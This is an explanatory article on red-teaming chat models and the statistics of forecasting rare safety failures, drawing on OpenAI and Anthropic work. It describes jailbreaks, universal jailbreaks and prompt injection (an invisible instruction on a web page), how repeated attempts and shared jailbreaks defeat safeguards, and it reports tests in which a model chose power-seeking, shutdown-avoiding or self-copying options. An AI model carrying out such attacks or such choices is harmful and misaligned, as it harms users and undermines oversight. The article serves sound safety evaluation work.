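# Human red-teaming, mass deployment of chat models, and automated attack generation

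## How chat models are tested before release, and how many people then use them

Red-teaming means probing an AI model for harmful or forbidden behaviour so that its developer can measure and fix the problem. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies red-team their chat models, the programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, before releasing them. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). By 2023 the practice was established enough that a US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

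At most a few thousand people test a chat model before its release. ChatGPT alone now has more than a billion weekly users. Some of them try to break it, and many more use it in situations that no tester thought of. Companies have started to supplement their human testers with attacks that language models write.

### What a chat model refuses, and the layers around it

A language model takes a string of words and assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a chat product builds its answer by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually train such a model in two stages (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that point it will continue a passage about poisons as readily as any other. In post-training, the developer pushes the model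 towards good responses by training it to imitate good example answers and maximise automatic grades. The developer also adds constraints against kinds of response it considers harmful, such as instructions for building a bomb or encouragement to self-harm.

Refusal is therefore a tendency the model learns in training, not a rule that the software enforces. The model samples each response from a distribution, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. It also learns from examples, which may not prepare it for an odd phrasing or a less common language.

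For this reason, developers often add a safeguard classifier, a separate model used only to score how dangerous the user's message, the chat model's answer, or both are. It blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. An attacker who finds a phrasing that gets around the chat model's training still has to get past the classifier, which the developer can retrain without changing the chat model. A low threshold causes more false alarms, where the classifier blocks harmless messages such as chemistry homework questions, but raising it lets more dangerous material through.

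Two further layers are easy to overlook. The developer sends the model a standing set of instructions, called the system prompt, with every query. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that a company may enforce some rules by monitoring use and acting against accounts, so those rules don't show up in any single answer. Testing the bare model is therefore different from testing the product the public gets, and results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

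### The vocabulary of attack

Imagine a library that runs a chat model to recommend novels. The library has trained it never to give away an ending.

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards exist to prevent. Suppose a model refuses to tell a reader how a novel ends. The reader then asks for a letter in which the heroine looks back on her life twenty years later, and the letter reveals the ending. This jailbreak is narrow because the reader may need a different trick for the next book.

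A **universal jailbreak** works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. In the library, it would be a single passage that a reader could paste before a question about any novel to reliably get the ending. Developers worry much more about these jailbreaks because one person can find one and post it online, where others can use it without any skill.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model act against higher-priority instructions, and it often appears in a web page, file or email that the model reads. For example, a reader might ask the library's model to summarise a review on a page with invisible text telling any AI system to recommend a brand of soup, and the model might then add that recommendation to its summary. The user is the victim of whoever wrote the page, so a test that only covers malicious users will miss the attack.

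A **threat model** is the list of harms, attackers and settings that a test is meant to examine. The library's threat model might list spoiled endings as the harm, curious readers as the attackers, and the English-language website as the setting. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The soup page is outside the library's list, so a test that keeps to the list will not cover it.

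**Coverage** is the range of failures a test has reached, compared with the range that could occur in use. The library's testers could try ten thousand variations on the heroine's letter and still cover very little if all of them were in English and about the same fifty novels.

### How a red-teaming exercise runs

In a round of red-teaming, somebody sets a goal, makes an attempt and judges the response, and the developer fixes what failed. In an early case, testers tried to get DALL-E to produce sexually explicit pictures despite its defences. They used "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden one, and found that a category of these got through. OpenAI then strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

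Besides this cycle, a full campaign involves a good deal of planning, which Ahmad and colleagues break into steps. The company first decides what it wants to know and picks testers accordingly. OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3. The company then chooses which version of the model to test. Testing a version without safety measures shows what the model can do, but not whether the planned safeguards will work. Next, the company gives testers instructions and an interface. A programming interface lets them send many queries automatically, while the ordinary consumer product keeps their testing closer to what users will do. Testers record their prompts, the model's responses, the type of harm and how serious they rate it.

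In red-teaming, a judge is the classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In a manual exercise, people make that decision. Either way, judging can be hard because it requires a policy, and sometimes none exists. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found cases where it unintentionally imitated the user's own voice without needing to be tricked. OpenAI decided that the model should keep to its preset voices, and built safeguards and a test for departures from them.

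The usual summary of the judging is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. If a tester makes fifty attempts at each of ten forbidden requests and succeeds once with each, the rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version the company used.

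After the fix, the company can rerun the testers' prompts on later models. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the ones people had found, and used another GPT-4-based classifier to check that the system refused or adequately reworded the requests. These tests take little time or money to repeat, but they are biased towards the kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed.

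Red-teaming results go out of date because a test captures the risks of one moment and models change. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists this first among the limits of the practice. ChatGPT has run on a series of models since its launch, and Chatterji and colleagues mention occasional updates between models to the weights (the numbers set during training) and the system prompt. The OpenAI page adds that as models grow more capable, testers need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work, for example, takes a biologist.

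### The two scales

OpenAI's published counts of ChatGPT users have risen steeply. Chatterji and colleagues count 700 million weekly users in July 2025, sending 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts it at 1.2 billion in late September. A brief from the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relays a Bloomberg report from early December in which OpenAI still gives a figure above 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users.

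Google's Gemini app has also passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year, according to figures from Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). A monthly count includes people who open the app only occasionally, so it shouldn't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly count. The two counts shouldn't be added together either, since many people presumably use both apps.

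For testing, the number of messages matters more than the number of users, because something can go wrong in any message. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.63 billion a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. A few weeks later, the total across all of OpenAI's ChatGPT products had passed 3 billion a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). A rough extrapolation for late 2026 can be made from the July 2025 figures, which work out at about 26 messages per user per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send around 4.4 billion messages a day. The true number could well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It could also be lower if the newest users are more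 casual.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares evaluations run on thousands of examples with the billions of queries a day that models receive in use. In its example, a jailbreaking technique fails in all of several thousand trials and looks useless, but works somewhere around the millionth try after release.

Human testing can be larger than that. In a very large hypothetical campaign, a thousand testers each working a forty-hour week and making an attempt every two minutes would make 1.2 million attempts. At the June 2025 rate, ChatGPT's consumer users sent that many messages in about forty seconds.

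This comparison is unfair to the testers, because they are trying to cause failures and most users are not. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, looking things up and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations. An hour of skilled attack surely reveals more failures than an hour of ordinary use. But even if only one message in ten thousand were an attempt to get round the safeguards (a made-up figure, chosen to be small), users would have been making about 260,000 attempts a day. At that rate, they would have passed the total for the whole imaginary campaign within five days. They would also have kept making attempts after that, and could have shared the ones that worked.

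Harmless messages also have to be considered, as the case of the imitated voice shows. In the same study, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. At the volume of June 2025, that is about 50 million messages a day on subjects where a bad answer could hurt someone who wasn't trying to attack the model. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly blocked one message in a thousand would have interrupted about 2.6 million a day, which gives a company a strong reason to set the threshold less strictly than its safety staff might like.

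ChatGPT's users also vary in the languages they write in and the tasks they bring. OpenAI reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. OpenAI sorts uses of ChatGPT into 53 categories, and users had tried twice as many distinct tasks after six months as they had at first. Fifty-three categories in just twenty languages make more than a thousand combinations, about one for each tester in the imaginary campaign, even before varying the harm, the attacker or the length of the conversation.

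In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a language model, writes the attacks. This attacker model sends them to the target model, the one under test, and a judge grades the responses. A developer with enough computing power can run millions of attempts without hiring anyone, and can repeat them whenever the target model changes. It is much less clear whether the attempts cover more kinds of attack, because a million rewordings of the heroine's letter would still be a single kind of attack. In November 2024 OpenAI wrote that the automated methods of the time tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work. Language models have become far more capable since then, both as attackers and as targets.

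## What a clean test can say about billions of uses

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 test messages to a chat model and the judge records no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails once in every 20,000 messages would pass this test about 60% of the time.

### From one message to a day of traffic

Let p be the chance that one use of the model ends in a failure, so that 1 − p is the chance that it goes well. If uses are independent of each other, the chance that N of them all go well is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

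1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million and N at a million, this comes to 63%. The expected number of failures is N × p, which here is one, though some days would have no failures and others two or three. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers but approximate the chance by N × p, which would make it 100%. That approximation is accurate only when N × p is well below one. With three million uses, the chance rises to 95%.

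Real messages don't all carry the same risk. Anthropic gives each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and multiplies the chances that each answer avoids the behaviour to get the chance of no failures at all. When the individual risks are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum, so p can stand for the average risk. At billions of messages a day, the chance of at least one failure is close to 100% for almost any realistic p, so the expected number of failures is more informative.

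### The rule of three

After n clean tests, the same formula shows how high p could be before a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so the limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of sets of n tests would include at least one failure.

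Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, worked through an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In it, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. By the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old agent would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

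In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use an exact interval that splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound. This raises the upper bound after 10,000 clean samples from 3 to about 3.7 in 10,000. They also show that a clean result at one temperature may not hold at another. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. When they sampled answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, they saw no harmful ones, but the same model and prompt produced four at 1.0.

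So the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after ten thousand tests without a failure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's consumer traffic in mid-2025, that rate would mean 750,000 failures a day. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, including one week's work by the thousand imaginary testers from the previous section.

| Clean tests | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures a day at 2.5 billion messages |
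|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 750,000 |
| 1.2 million (the imaginary campaign) | 2.5 in a million | 6,250 |
| 7.5 billion | 4 in 10 billion | 1 |

To be 95% confident that a model would average fewer than one failure a day, a developer would need more than 7.5 billion clean tests. That is three days of ChatGPT's traffic, or about 120 years of work for the thousand testers. Even then, if failures averaged one a day, the upper limit those tests would set, at least one would occur on 63% of days. Lowering that to 5% of days would take nearly 150 billion clean tests, all on the same version of the model.

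These figures are upper limits, so 750,000 is not a forecast. The failure rate that best fits a clean test is zero. Winkler and colleagues argue for combining the test with prior knowledge. In the X-ray example, they start from the old agent's record and, after a clean test on 167 patients, put the new agent's risk at 0.022%, far below 1.8%. A developer could similarly start from the failure rate of its previous model, if the two models are similar enough.

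Without such a record, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely, the average estimate after 10,000 clean tests is about 250,000 failures a day. Another standard "uninformative" assumption gives 125,000, and the test can't show which assumption is right.

### Testers, judges and copied exploits

The rule of three also depends on the tests being a random sample of what people will send. Red-teamers don't sample that way because they are looking for failures. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplies, and a red-teamer would find very few failures by testing ordinary requests of this kind.

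The mismatch can make a clean test better or worse evidence than the rule implies. If attacks are harder for the model to handle than ordinary messages, 10,000 attacks without a failure are reassuring about ordinary use of the same kind. They provide no direct evidence about kinds of message that no tester sent. If these make up 1% of traffic, the test result is consistent with the model failing on every one, which would mean 25 million failures a day. General experience with chat models, rather than the test, is the reason nobody would believe that of a decent one.

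*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The ceiling is therefore higher for any group that the test covers thinly. If 50 of the 10,000 messages were in Burmese, the ceiling for Burmese is 3/50, or 6%.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of language. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in 7 million. For the rewording most likely to produce one, the chance was about one in 700. Running a test prompt ten thousand times therefore gives a precise figure for that prompt, but the figure may be far off for similar wordings.

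Anthropic distinguishes this mismatch between test and use from the difference in scale. A beta test, in which some real users try the model early, reduces the mismatch, although people may later use the model differently. Sampling real traffic reduces it further but can only happen after release.

A clean result also depends on the judge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a trial reports no adverse events. For a chat model, if the judge is known to catch a share s of failures, the ceiling on the failure rate after n clean tests is 3/(n × s). With a judge that catches 60%, the ceiling after 10,000 clean tests is 5 failures in 10,000 rather than 3. The correction doesn't work for a type of failure that the judge never catches, because s is then zero.

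The calculation so far has also treated all failures as equally serious. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts any answer the judge doesn't label "safe and coherent" as a failure, so gibberish counts along with harmful advice. That makes sense for measuring reliability. But 750,000 garbled answers a day would be a nuisance, while even one set of working instructions for a weapon might be a catastrophe. A developer therefore needs a separate tolerable failure rate for each level of severity. The worst failures need the lowest rates, and confirming those rates takes the most tests.

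The last assumption is that the test results are independent. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs may be correlated, for instance through conditions on the servers, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. Reusing test material has a similar effect. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 basic prompts with 100 trivial variations each, and all the variations of a prompt succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has only 100 tests, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%.

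In use, failures probably depend on one another mostly because people copy jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak is so odd that nobody sends it by chance, but then someone posts it online and 100,000 people try it the next day. If it works every time, the failure rate on 2.5 billion messages rises by one in 25,000, although the model hasn't changed. A random sample of the earlier traffic, however large, would not have included the jailbreak. But the developer may be able to stop all 100,000 failures at once by blocking that one jailbreak.

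### The frequency problem and the search problem

The copied jailbreak and the failures in ordinary use are different problems. The **frequency problem** is how often the model fails when people use it normally. It depends on the average failure rate, and the harm grows roughly with the number of messages. The **search problem** is whether someone determined to get a forbidden answer can find an input that produces it. One success may be enough, so the average failure rate across everyone else's messages hardly matters.

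A model can do well on overall failure rate and badly on resistance to attack, or the reverse. If one person a day uses a reliable jailbreak, the failure rate is negligible, but the safeguards have failed against that person. A model could also resist every known attack and still give dangerous medical advice in one ordinary conversation in 100,000.

Let q be the chance that a single attempt by an attacker succeeds. After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

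1 − (1 − q)^k

The earlier formula also gives one attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, with the attacker's number of attempts in place of the public's number of uses. If q is one in a thousand, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts and 95% in 3,000. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a success rate of 3 in 10,000, and at that rate an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding. If we assume again that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the developer ran tests has about a 50% chance, and one who makes ten times as many has about a 91% chance. Under that assumption, the attacker's chance depends on the ratio of attempts to tests.

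Angell and colleagues tested how repeating harmful requests affected five small open models, using 313 requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%, and Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are much weaker than today's leading ones, and the experiment used no safeguard classifier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current commercial product. But a low score on a single try doesn't show that a model will keep refusing when a request is repeated.

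Putting the average single-try success rate into the formula won't reliably give the later figures either. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each forbidden request its own q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose 100 requests have an average q of 1%, so the attack success rate on a first try is 1%. If every request has that same q, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one request succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, 100 attempts at each will break only one, and so will a million.

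Real models fall in between. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts accumulate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance over many mathematical problems or jailbreaking prompts shrinks more slowly, following a power law, because the hardest ones remain after the easy ones have been solved or have succeeded. In Feng and colleagues' model, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α), where a smaller α means that more requests have a q close to zero. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, about 40% of the unbroken requests remain unbroken after ten times as many attempts.

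The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a method based on simple changes to the text did worse than another method on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer that ranks threats by first-try success could therefore focus on the wrong one.

More tests help with both problems in different ways. For the frequency problem, running ten times as many tests without a failure lowers the ceiling on the failure rate tenfold, if the tests resemble ordinary use. A developer can decide what failure rate it will tolerate and work out how many tests it needs. Extrapolating from the riskiest queries may reduce that number.

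For the search problem, running ten times as many tests of the same kind only keeps pace with an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts, and it helps little against one who tries a different kind of attack. A single successful attack in testing is more useful, because it proves that an attack can work and gives the developer something to fix.

The developer can also limit k. If it closes an account after 50 suspicious attempts and q is one in a thousand, the owner of one account has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the ban. Someone with 60 accounts is back to 3,000 attempts and a 95% chance, as are 60 strangers who each try 50 times and share whatever works.

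## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other queries came to failing. Two queries can both pass a test even though one produces a harmful answer once in a thousand samples and the other once in a billion. A developer that measures this probability for every test query can use the highest values to estimate what failures a far larger number of queries would produce.

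Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting rare failures from small tests in February 2025. Their method gives a best guess at the failure rate, which can be much lower than the ceiling given by the rule of three. But the developer has to make an assumption about queries too rare to appear in the test.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The developer starts by estimating the elicitation probability p of each test query. They can draw many answers and calculate the share that show the unwanted behaviour. They can also calculate the probability that the model answers with exactly one chosen harmful sentence. This takes less compute because it needs only a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other harmful answer.

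Each probability then becomes a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, so that one in 10,000 and one in 100 million are far apart. The outer logarithm keeps extrapolated probabilities from exceeding 1. A straight line through values of log p would eventually cross that limit, but ψ can rise indefinitely as p approaches 1.

Next, the developer ranks the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. Anthropic takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them by least squares:

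log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the highest score among n queries, the developer sets S to 1/n, solves for ψ, and turns the result back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The same relationship can be written as a power law, in which −log p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

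In an example with invented numbers, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has a probability of one in 100 million. The line through these scores has a slope of about −3.3 and an intercept of about −14.3.

| Queries (invented example) | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | test |
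| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

If the developer had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, it would almost certainly have seen no failure. But a set of 100,000 similar queries probably includes one that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

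Anthropic forecasts three quantities this way. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, one query in 100,000 exceeds a threshold of 10%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, which is a little over 40% at 100,000 queries.

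The line also implies an average failure rate of about 6 in a million. If all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages resembled the test queries, about 14,000 would fail each day. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5 million. But about 99% of those 14,000 failures would come from queries riskier than any in the test, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the line staying straight beyond the range tested.

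### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under its central theorem, if the distribution of the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. One arises from heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values keep getting much larger, and another from distributions with a hard upper limit. The third, the Gumbel family, arises from many distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential.

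For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

Far out in the tail, e^(−(x−μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε for tiny ε. So log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β. Anthropic argues that individual scores also have this straight tail when their maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Anthropic expects them to by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. Picking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, though a crude one, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is suggestive at best, and the case for the method rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

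### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Anthropic tried to elicit information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each. Anthropic removed queries that already contained a key term of the answer, then measured how likely each remaining query was to draw a fixed harmful sentence from four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pre-trained-only versions of both. The researchers randomly split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used the test sets to forecast the deployment results, then compared the forecasts with the measured results. The longest forecasts spanned almost three orders of magnitude.

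For comparison, they also made forecasts from a log-normal fit. They assumed that all the scores follow a bell curve (which makes −log p log-normal), estimated its mean and spread from the whole test set, and calculated how high the maximum of n draws should be. This forecast therefore depends mostly on typical queries, unlike the line, which depends only on the ten riskiest.

A second experiment covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 system prompts that gave the model ordinary jobs, such as medical or sales assistant. The forecast estimated how likely the model was to choose the misaligned option under the worst of these prompts. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high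 or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the chosen sentences were often so unlikely that this made no practical difference. The average error in the probability itself stayed below 0.02. Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and Anthropic reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method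 gives no uncertainty estimate, so a developer making a single forecast can't tell whether it belongs to that 28%.

A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated worst-query risk for dangerous substances 34% of the time, while the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal fit's by only 0.08.

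The log-normal fit is sometimes more accurate. When Anthropic averaged the model's choices over random sets of ten questions, the log-normal forecasts had an average error of 0.056 in plain probability, compared with 0.073 for the line. Anthropic also acknowledges that multiple-choice answers are a weak guide to what a model would do when given real work.

In the most realistic experiment, which was smaller, Anthropic drew 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term, instead of using a fixed sentence. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment query would be riskier than the riskiest test query. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted a success rate above half 75%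 of the time.

All these deployments were small enough for Anthropic to check its forecasts against measured results. Going from 10,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic would span more than five orders of magnitude. Anthropic argues that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but tests over three orders of magnitude provide little evidence about whether the line stays straight over the next two or three.

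### Dividing a budget between two attackers

The forecasts can also help a developer decide which attacker model to use. A small model can write many attacks for the price of a few from a larger model, but the larger model's attacks are usually better. Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. It sampled 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extrapolated from each sample, and predicted which model would find the most effective query on the same budget.

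Across 223 combinations of prices and budgets, the prediction was right 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% from always naming the more frequent winner. Many of the contests were close, though, and in those a wrong choice matters little. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the prediction was right 79% of the time.

In one case, Sonnet's worst query was riskier than Haiku's when each model generated the same number of queries, and Sonnet's line also rose faster. Haiku still came out ahead in the forecast because the same budget bought ten times as many of its queries, and measurements confirmed this. A developer that compared the two models on equal numbers of attacks would have wrongly chosen Sonnet.

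The comparison only covers how effective the best query is, not how many different kinds of attack each model finds.

### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out the sources of the forecast's errors mathematically. One is noise with an upward bias. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 test scores. The true rarity of that score varies from test to test, and on a logarithmic scale it averages about 1.8 times the assumed rarity, while the tenth-highest score is only about 5% rarer than assumed. The fitted scores therefore climb too quickly, and the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average bias equals the effect of making the deployment 2.2 times bigger. In the invented example, that would turn a true worst-query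 risk of 1% at 10,000 queries into a forecast of about 2.7%.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on whether the tail is straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, as they do for a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster.

The dangerous error arises when the test misses a rare kind of query that fails much more often than the rest. If a share ε of queries is of this kind, the chance that m test queries miss it and N deployment queries include it is

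(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

With ε at one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including none of the rare kind, while a day of ChatGPT's traffic would contain about 25,000 of them. When the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them gives no information about the rare ones. A better curve wouldn't help, because no forecast based only on common queries can predict the scores of unrelated rare ones. This is also the main weakness of such forecasts against attackers, who look for those rare kinds of query.

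The paper's ICML 2026 abstract, under the earlier title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as typical and calls it "the safety-favorable direction". In the later version, however, Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one illustrative case, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

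Even the direction of the error can depend on the size of the test. In a related analysis of one small model, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test were too low on average when the test had 1,000 prompts and too high when it had 25,000. Some of that over-prediction may be an artefact, because the larger deployment's 250,000 prompts were drawn with repeats from a pool of about 121,000, so its highest score could not exceed the pool's. Because forecasts can also be too low, a developer can't treat the usual upward bias as a safety margin.

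Everything so far assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Anthropic ensured this by splitting one pool at random, and its simulated attackers, unlike real ones, didn't adapt to the model's answers. A developer can reduce the mismatch with real use by running a beta test, building the test from past usage, or replaying real conversations through the new model (deployment simulation).

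However, the forecast can fail even when the two distributions closely resemble each other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by giving each of N deployment queries a 2/N chance of being a very risky kind. For large N, this change has little effect on standard measures of the distance between distributions. Yet the deployment has an 86% chance of containing at least one risky query, and the gap between its worst score and the forecast can be arbitrarily large.

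A developer can make a better forecast if it assumes a limit on how different the tails are. Suppose it believes that risky queries will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test, at every level of risk. It can then forecast for ten times as many queries as it expects. In the invented example, the worst-query risk at 100,000 queries would rise from one in 10 to about one in 3. The developer has to base this limit on something other than the test, perhaps on how much the traffic changed after earlier releases.

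Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so most tests contained none. On passwords the model hadn't trained on, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 after ordinary training to keep the secret. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

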